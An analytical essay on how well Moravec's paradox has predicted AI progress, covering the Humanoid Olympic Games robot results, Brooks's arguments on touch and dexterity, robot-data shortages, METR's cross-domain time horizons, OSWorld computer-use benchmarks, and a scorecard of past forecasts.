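In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set fifteen household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. He chose tasks beyond what he thought robots could then do. The robots he had seen had no force sensing at the wrist, no sense of touch and little control of individual fingers, and he guessed from videos that they could place things only to within one to three centimetres. To win, a team had to submit an uncut video of a robot doing a task without human control in at most ten times Holson's own time.

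Three months later Physical Intelligence published its attempts in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). As far as is known, no outside laboratory has repeated the results. The company's engineers fine-tuned their latest model, based on π0.6, for each task, using under nine hours of data in most cases.

| Event | Gold-medal task | Best result within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Pull open a self-closing door and go through | Gold |
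| Laundry | Hang up a men's dress shirt with one sleeve inside out | Silver, for turning a sock inside out |
| Tools | Pick out a key and turn it in a lock | Gold |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange without tools | Silver, for using a dog-waste bag |
| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Gold |

The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. It could peel the orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules, so the company didn't count that task. Press reports of 11 completed tasks out of 15 seem to include the orange. A Chinese company has since claimed the orange-peeling event, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, but this claim is also unverified.

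Across the tasks, the robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time and got 72 per cent of the way through on average. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary multimodal model that had no earlier training on robot data. It failed every task and got 9 per cent of the way through on average. The difference suggests that earlier training on other chores helps a robot learn a new one.

A robot can win a medal with one good video, but a useful household robot has to succeed nearly every time. A robot that succeeds at each chore 52 per cent of the time would finish five in a row about once in 26 attempts. Physical Intelligence's conditions were also somewhat easier than Holson's. For example, its robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson wanted the keys dropped into the robot's hand. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson called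 the results "incredibly impressive" but warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might defeat the robot. He expects a delay like Waymo's, though people can often tolerate more mistakes from a household robot than from a car. They could tolerate a robot that drops one plate in a thousand, but not one that leaves the gas on that often.

### Tests outside the company

Few people other than their developers have tested such robots in ordinary homes. Nobody seems to have published an independent trial of a 2026 model in unfamiliar homes that reports both its speed and how often a person had to step in. The closest evidence is older or comes from the developers.

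In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in unfamiliar homes, where it had the model clear dishes and tidy bedrooms. After training in about 100 other homes, the model did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves. This suggests that unfamiliar rooms are a manageable problem for simple tidying, though the company chose the tasks.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier model, π0, on their own robot, using tasks they chose themselves and no fine-tuning. On average, the model got a little over 40 per cent of the way through a task, and it sometimes froze. In a Stanford competition that year, entrants' programs attempted 50 long household tasks in a simulated home. The winner scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished work.

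These results are too old to show what the best robots can do now. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its models do tasks lasting more than ten minutes, and the humanoid maker Figure has released videos of a new model. Better comparisons may be coming. Organisers planned a range of humanoid challenges for a conference in December 2026, with help from the US standards institute NIST, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

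### Whether dexterity needs touch

Three months before the Robot Olympics results, Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that no amount of video would teach humanoid robots to use their hands as people do. He was referring to Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids mainly on videos of people doing chores.

Advocates of this approach point out that machines learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write fluent text from large amounts of raw data. Brooks replies that the data were not raw. Speech software splits sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods engineers developed for telephone networks. Image software keeps neighbouring points of a picture together, and language models receive text that another program has divided into tokens. Engineers knew how to prepare these signals because people had long recorded sounds, pictures and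 words for other people to hear, see or read. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

Brooks then argues that human hands depend on touch. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure sensors, and biologists have identified fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

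The films show that touch makes a practised person much faster, but the woman filmed still lit the match without it, so they don't prove that the task requires touch. She had relied on touch all her life and had no time to learn to do without it, whereas a robot that trains with cameras learns to use their images from the start. The argument about prepared data is also open to doubt, because Brooks acknowledges that he and most other experts misjudged what language models would need.

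Holson works with Brooks at Robust.AI, and Brooks cited the fifteen tasks to support his case. After the results came in, Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. A camera near the fingers can capture the rubber tips bending or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can estimate the force from those images.

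This refutes the claim that those tasks need force sensors or human-like hands. It also weakens Brooks's broader claim that visual data "alone can't possibly be enough" for a robot to become dexterous. Brooks had singled out two of Holson's tasks, cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand and hanging up the dress shirt. Physical Intelligence's robot failed to hang up the shirt but did the cleaning within months, although a pincer is easier to clean than a five-fingered hand.

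But Brooks was writing about humanoids that could take over any manual job, and the tasks in the test are far more limited. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently, he answered that people often reach into a bag they can't see into, recognise the objects by feel and pull out the right one. Cameras on the wrist won't help much inside the bag. Physical Intelligence also trained its robots on recordings of robots under human control, rather than just on videos of people. Each picture in those recordings came with the exact movement that followed, which a video of a person washing a pan doesn't provide.

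### A shortage of 100,000 years

Recordings of robots under human control are scarce. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence said on a Sequoia Capital podcast that the internet has no free supply of data on robot actions, so the company has to create its own. To estimate the size of the shortage, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated in the journal *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that a large language model learns from.

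LeCun's figure of 20 trillion tokens leads to a similar estimate. That is about 15 trillion words, which would take 114,000 years to read without a break at 250 words a minute. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a little over one year. By this measure, robots are short of data by a factor of about 100,000.

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years may overstate the problem. A four-year-old handles most objects well after 16,000 waking hours, so the skill can't require 100,000 years of practice. The figure is closer to what robots would need if they learned to move as inefficiently as language models learn to write. Robot models also build on multimodal models trained on web data, so they don't have to learn everything from robot data.

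Still, 100,000 years is about 880 million hours. The start-up Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 a week. At that rate it would need about 1,700 years to collect the rest. Money could speed this up. Paying people $20 an hour to demonstrate tasks for 880 million hours would cost about $18 billion, plus the cost of the robots. The largest technology companies could afford that if they were confident it would work.

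There are three cheaper possibilities, and Goldberg is doubtful about two of them.

- **Video of people.** There is plenty of it, but it is hard to recover the exact motion of a hand from a flat picture, and the forces don't appear at all. Physical Intelligence found in December 2025 that its models got better at learning from such video as they trained on more varied robot data. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that adding human video roughly doubled some scores in new situations. Video may therefore make robot data go further without replacing it.
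- **Simulation.** A computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, and many real robots learned to walk this way. Goldberg thinks it has worked much less well for handling objects, where errors in simulated friction or cloth can spoil a grasp.
- **Robots at work.** Goldberg prefers this one. Engineers use conventional programming to make a robot good enough to sell, and it then collects data as it works. Waymo's taxis do this, as do the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded.

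If 100,000 robots worked 16 hours a day, they would record 880 million hours in about a year and a half. But robots have to be useful before anyone will buy 100,000 of them. What they record also depends on the jobs they already do, so years of sorting parcels would teach a robot little about handling socks.

### Telling a bad body from a bad learner

Physical Intelligence trained its model on data from people doing the chores by controlling its robots, so the hardware was good enough for those chores and the failures came mostly from the model. This fits the opinion its researchers gave on the Sequoia Capital podcast, that intelligence limits robots more than hardware does.

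Remote control can also reveal poor hardware. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, 1X's humanoid robot for homes, while an employee controlled it through a headset. Neo took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to load three things into a dishwasher. Some of the delay came from the controls, but even with a person directing it, the robot was many times slower than a person doing the same tasks.

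Brooks says that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real factory work, so most factory robots use the same kind of two-fingered gripper he used in the 1970s. Walking robots can also fall on people. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much and topples from twice the height, so its fall releases sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized robot while it is walking. He and Holson both favour putting the arms on a wheeled base, which avoids most of this danger.

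It is hard to tell whether a robot fails because it has too little data or because it learns poorly from the data it has. The ordinary multimodal model failed all of Holson's tasks because it lacked experience with robots, and more data would have helped. But even with that experience, Physical Intelligence's model needed about eight hours of demonstrations to learn to turn a sock inside out, which a child can learn from a few demonstrations. Holson estimates that each step towards handling new tables, lighting and socks takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase the eight hours to 800, or twenty weeks of full-time demonstrations for one chore, unless the models learn more from each hour.

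## What the gap has predicted so far

How long robots take to get through such steps depends on how fast they improve. In July 2025 METR compared the speed of progress in several fields, including two that involve seeing or steering. Some forecasts about robots, driving and mathematics are now old enough to check.

### How fast different fields improve

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extends the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, from software to other fields. It combines published test scores with estimates of how long people need for each task, and assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, then

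odds of success = *e*<sup>*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the slope *β* sets how quickly they fall as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks the slope was about 0.6, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by *e*<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8. For a model with a 100-minute horizon, the curve gives the following values.

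| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 3.3 to 1 | 77 |
| 50 minutes | 1.8 to 1 | 65 |
| 100 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 200 minutes | 0.55 to 1 | 35 |
| 400 minutes | 0.30 to 1 | 23 |

The same model would succeed on 80 per cent of tasks of about 20 minutes, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute. A 50 per cent horizon is therefore a poor guide to performance in work such as driving, where people expect almost no failures.

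For many tests METR had only an overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and worked backwards to the horizon that would produce that score. For example, if every task on a test takes a person two minutes and a model gets 40 per cent of them right, its horizon is about one and a quarter minutes.

In software, science questions and mathematics contests, METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast, roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, but no field had clearly stalled.

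A 50-fold deficit is between five and six doublings. At a doubling time of four months, a lagging field would need just under two years to reach the leaders' present level. It would need three years at 196 days, the average METR (2026) gives for software since 2019, and more than nine years at Tesla's 20 months. The leaders would also improve in that time. If both fields double every four months, the lagging field stays two years behind. If the lagging field doubles every 20 months while the leaders still double every four, it falls another 28-fold behind in two years. Forecasters who agree on the size of the gap could therefore differ by many years on when it will close.

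Video is an awkward case for the gap because a video's length has little effect on how well models answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81.7 per cent right on videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR concluded that a time horizon wasn't a suitable measure for video. But if perception itself were the obstacle, models should have done much worse on the longer videos.

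METR warned that any single result was noisy because many of the tests lacked proper timings of people. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them easier to train for than real work. Computer use was the only field with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether lagging fields usually catch up. METR's sources included RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, but its main findings didn't include a rate of progress for manipulation.

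### Why the driving figure is hard to compare

METR calculated Tesla's figure differently, starting with the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the person at the wheel takes over. The website Tesla FSD Tracker collects this data from surveys and tracking apps. METR converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. A car that fails at a constant rate, once every *k* minutes on average, has an even chance of lasting *k* × ln 2 minutes. One disengagement every 200 minutes therefore gives a horizon of about 139 minutes. Drivers may use the system only where they already trust it, which would make the horizon look longer.

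An earlier version of the analysis, *Cross-domain time horizon*, put Tesla's horizon at about the same level as software's. By that estimate, Tesla's system wasn't far behind other AI in 2025, but it was improving more slowly.

A long drive is also an unusual kind of long task, because it splits into mostly independent pieces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because the problems are independent. A ten-hour programming job usually doesn't split this way, because each part depends on what the programmer did earlier.

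Tesla may also be the wrong company to measure. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but couldn't include it, because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017. Even 1,000 miles at 30 miles an hour is 33 hours of driving, which METR's method would convert to a horizon of 23 hours. METR considers its software measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. METR said it was unclear how to interpret Waymo's claim, but if it is even roughly right, driving, a sensorimotor skill, had a longer horizon in 2017 than software did in 2025.

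### Computer use a year later

Computer use gives a better test of METR's comparison because newer scores exist. The best-known benchmark, *OSWorld*, gives a model a working computer and asks it to do small jobs such as adding page numbers to a document. People take about two minutes on a typical task. A model has to find things on a screen and move a pointer to them, which is a very limited form of recognition and movement. In the original study, the model clicked in the wrong place in more than three-quarters of 550 sampled failures, often after planning the right steps.

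In 2025, when the best system scored 42.5 per cent on OSWorld, Epoch AI expected scores above 85 per cent by the end of the year, which appears to have been about half a year too optimistic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent in June 2026, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent on 1 August and the top agent at 90.2 per cent. The students who tried the original version of OSWorld scored 72 per cent.

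OSWorld scores overstate how well models handle a screen. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark found that a model could do about 15 per cent of the tasks by typing commands, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30 per cent with short programs. About 10 per cent of the tasks had serious errors, so a score of 90 may be close to the maximum. The maintainers rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025, which makes earlier and later scores hard to compare.

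*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, the group behind the original, is much harder. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model files an expenses claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while a new email changes what it has to do. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and missing one means failing the task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and scored 54.8 per cent when partly finished work counted. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 for every task it finished.

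METR's formula can turn these scores into rough horizons. If every task took the median time, Opus 4.8's horizon would be about 13 minutes on the old test and 20 minutes on the new one. In March 2025 the best models had a computer-use horizon of one or two minutes, so it has doubled every four to six months, much as METR's comparison implied. Software horizons have also grown, and computer use has not caught up. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's software horizon at 16 hours or more, about 50 times the longer of the two computer-use estimates.

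These horizons are only approximate because the curve fits the new test badly. Based on Claude Opus 4.7's overall score, the curve predicts nearly 40 per cent success on half-hour tasks. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20 to 24 per cent of tasks under 45 minutes, and neither completed any over 163 minutes.

The reasons for failure have changed more than the size of the deficit. *OSWorld 2.0* found that models now click and write code well enough, but forget instructions, miss messages that arrive midway through a task, guess when they should ask, and don't check their work. Some failures still look like Moravec's paradox. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement that a person would close without thinking drifts across the screen, and the close button has moved by the time the model clicks on it. But only six of the 108 tasks have a screen that keeps changing like this, so poor timing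 can explain only a small part of the low score.

The same study found that models did badly on 76 per cent of the tasks that take people over two hours, 57 per cent of the medium-length ones, and 44 per cent of those that take under half an hour. So tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for models too, rather than easier. Yet models did well on only 11 per cent of the shortest tasks.

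### Erdil's order of automation

Erdil's essay of December 2024 ranked kinds of work by how soon AI would automate them, though he warned that he had less evidence than he would like. He put four kinds first:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely

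He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come later. He didn't expect all face-to-face work to hold out, because teachers and pharmacists, for example, need little dexterity.

Nearly two years later, the ranking looks right for the occupations Erdil named. AI solves research-level mathematics problems and completes large programming jobs, while robots still fail about half the time at household chores they have trained for. It is less clear whether the ranking holds for research as a whole, since reviewers rejected the work of the agents that spent six days on two unpublished AI questions. Management is hard to score because Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive while people kept the jobs, and a company can't easily tell how much of a good decision came from AI.

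Erdil deserves only modest credit for this. Language models were already writing code in December 2024, and robots were already bad at housework, so a forecaster who assumed that the leading fields would stay ahead would have produced much the same list. Erdil also ranked software early partly because programmers have put so much code online. Evolution and the supply of data would both explain the outcome, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. AI hasn't fully automated any of these occupations yet, so the order in which it will do so is still unknown.

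Taxi driving is a clear exception. Erdil expected any job that relies heavily on perception and movement to be hard to automate, and to be automated only after the jobs at the top of his list. Waymo's driverless cars now carry paying passengers, while people still run companies and direct research. The public could already hail these cars in San Francisco when he wrote. Driving is easier than plumbing in one important way, because a plumber has to handle objects and a car should avoid touching them. A ranking based on dexterity would have been more accurate than one that treats perception and movement together.

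### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists the predictions most closely related to the gap. Their outcomes come from Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and a later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

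| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right; Waymo served five at the end of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Disputed; Waymo has offered something close since 2024 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Right; no demonstration, according to Brooks |
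| Robots that carry parcels from the van into the house | 2028 | Very likely right |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Very likely right |
| Dexterous robot hands, widely available | 2030 | Open; he also expects them by 2040 |
| A robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. Some rely directly on the gap. Next to his prediction about robots getting around homes, he wrote in 2018, "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots."

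The taxi prediction for 2032 is his most doubtful. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had predicted. He doesn't count the prediction as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and because Waymo's cars are more restricted than human drivers in where they stop. But when he scored the 50-city prediction in mid-2026, he accepted services with remote helpers. By that standard, the 2032 prediction was at least eight years too late, unless it also requires a taxi to stop exactly where the passenger asks.

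He was confident about the 50 cities because he expected Waymo to serve ten by the end of 2026 and didn't think it could grow fivefold in a year. By October Waymo was in 15 markets, some covering several large cities. It would still have to grow very fast to prove him wrong before 2028.

"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right. Writing "no earlier than 2100" beside every item in the table would have produced a nearly perfect record so far, without indicating when to expect any of them. Brooks's lower limits were useful in 2018 because others were promising much more. He collected 20 predictions from car and technology executives, and by his count none of the 18 that had come due by January 2026 had come true. Brooks's deadlines are riskier than his lower limits, and he has done less well on them. He expected that by 2025 people would be using an assistant that could hold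 a conversation, remember its long-term context and avoid obvious repetition. In January 2026 he judged that too optimistic, because language models still had no lasting memory.

#### Brooks's predictions to 2036

In March 2025 he added five predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036, which he later collected in Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. Two concern robots and driving:

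- The dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and how often people have to intervene will decide whether they make a profit.

The others are about quantum computers, replacements for today's neural networks, and ways of keeping language models under control.

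Brooks bases the first prediction on his view that robot companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots on the wrong thing. He thinks they treat a robot like a character in a video game and ignore its weight and the forces on it. He also points out that robot grippers with suction cups improved a great deal between 2018 and 2026, while jointed hands progressed very slowly. The cup changes shape to fit the object, so the robot needs much less control. His prediction could therefore be right about hands even if specialised grippers take over much of the work.

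Brooks's prediction will be hard to score, because "pathetic" has no agreed meaning and he allows that dexterity may improve "markedly" and still be pathetic. A robot that took three times as long as a person to unpack a dishwasher would be a poor match for human hands but still very useful. The prediction would be easier to check if it specified a set of tasks, a speed and a failure rate.

### Two forecasts about chores

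In September 2025, Benjie Holson set 15 specific household challenges for robots and expected many of them to be nine to twelve months away. About three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence showed its robots attempting 11 of them and succeeding at most of those. However, Holson was forecasting when a robot could complete a task in a single good video, not when it could work reliably in an unfamiliar house.

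AI researchers made the opposite mistake in a 2016 survey by AI Impacts and its partners, which asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. The median answer for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker was a little under six years, or about 2022. The median for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for university students, was about 34 years, or around 2050. Each researcher answered for only a few of the tasks, so the medians are rough.

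The researchers had forecast that machines would master laundry nearly three decades before mathematics, but mathematics came first. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scores 98 per cent on research-level problems that are harder than the Putnam's. Robots can now fold shirts, but nobody seems to have shown in an independent trial that one can keep up with a shop worker. Moravec had published his paradox 28 years before the forecast, and anyone who relied on it would have ranked the two tasks more accurately than the researchers did.

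### Scoring order and dates separately

The laundry forecast is the best evidence that the gap can predict the order in which AI gains abilities, because the experts expected a different order and were wrong. AI also remains better at software than at computer use, as the gap predicts. But AI could drive taxis before it could do the research and management that were supposed to come first, and computers could name the objects in photographs years before they could write a decent essay, although sight is far older than writing. These two failed predictions concern navigation and recognition, while both of the robot chores that still lag involve hands. So far the gap has predicted the lateness of manipulation fairly well, but it has been a poor guide to everything else that evolved early.

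The record on dates is worse. The table lists forecasts that gave a specific date or limit and have had time to go wrong.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: first broadly competent robots | 2000 | 2010 | Not by 2026 | At least 16 years too early |
| AI researchers: folding laundry at a shop worker's speed | 2016 | About 2022 | Apparently not by 2026 | At least 4 years too early |
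| AI researchers: matching the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | About 2050 | By 2026, judging by harder problems | More than 20 years too late |
| Brooks: driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a city | 2018 | 2032 or later | 2024, on a loose reading | At least 8 years too late |
| Epoch AI: more than 85 per cent on OSWorld | 2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | About half a year too early |
| Holson: many of his household tasks | 2025 | Mid to late 2026 | December 2025 | 5 to 9 months too late |

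Of the four forecasts about physical tasks, two were too early and two were too late. Moving all four later because of Moravec's paradox would have improved two and made the other two worse. Six forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, and they aren't a fair sample, since people remember forecasts that went badly wrong. The two most recent forecasts have the smallest errors mainly because they covered only a few months.

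Forecasters have done better when they could extend a measured trend. Moravec followed the price of chips and correctly predicted the decade in which brain-scale computing speed would become cheap. METR found that AI was improving at computer use about as fast as at software tasks, and that has roughly held for a year. Robot manipulation has no comparable record. The Robot Olympics gave success rates for one company's robots at one moment. To calculate how fast robots are improving, a forecaster would need the same tasks repeated under the same conditions in 2026 and again in later years.
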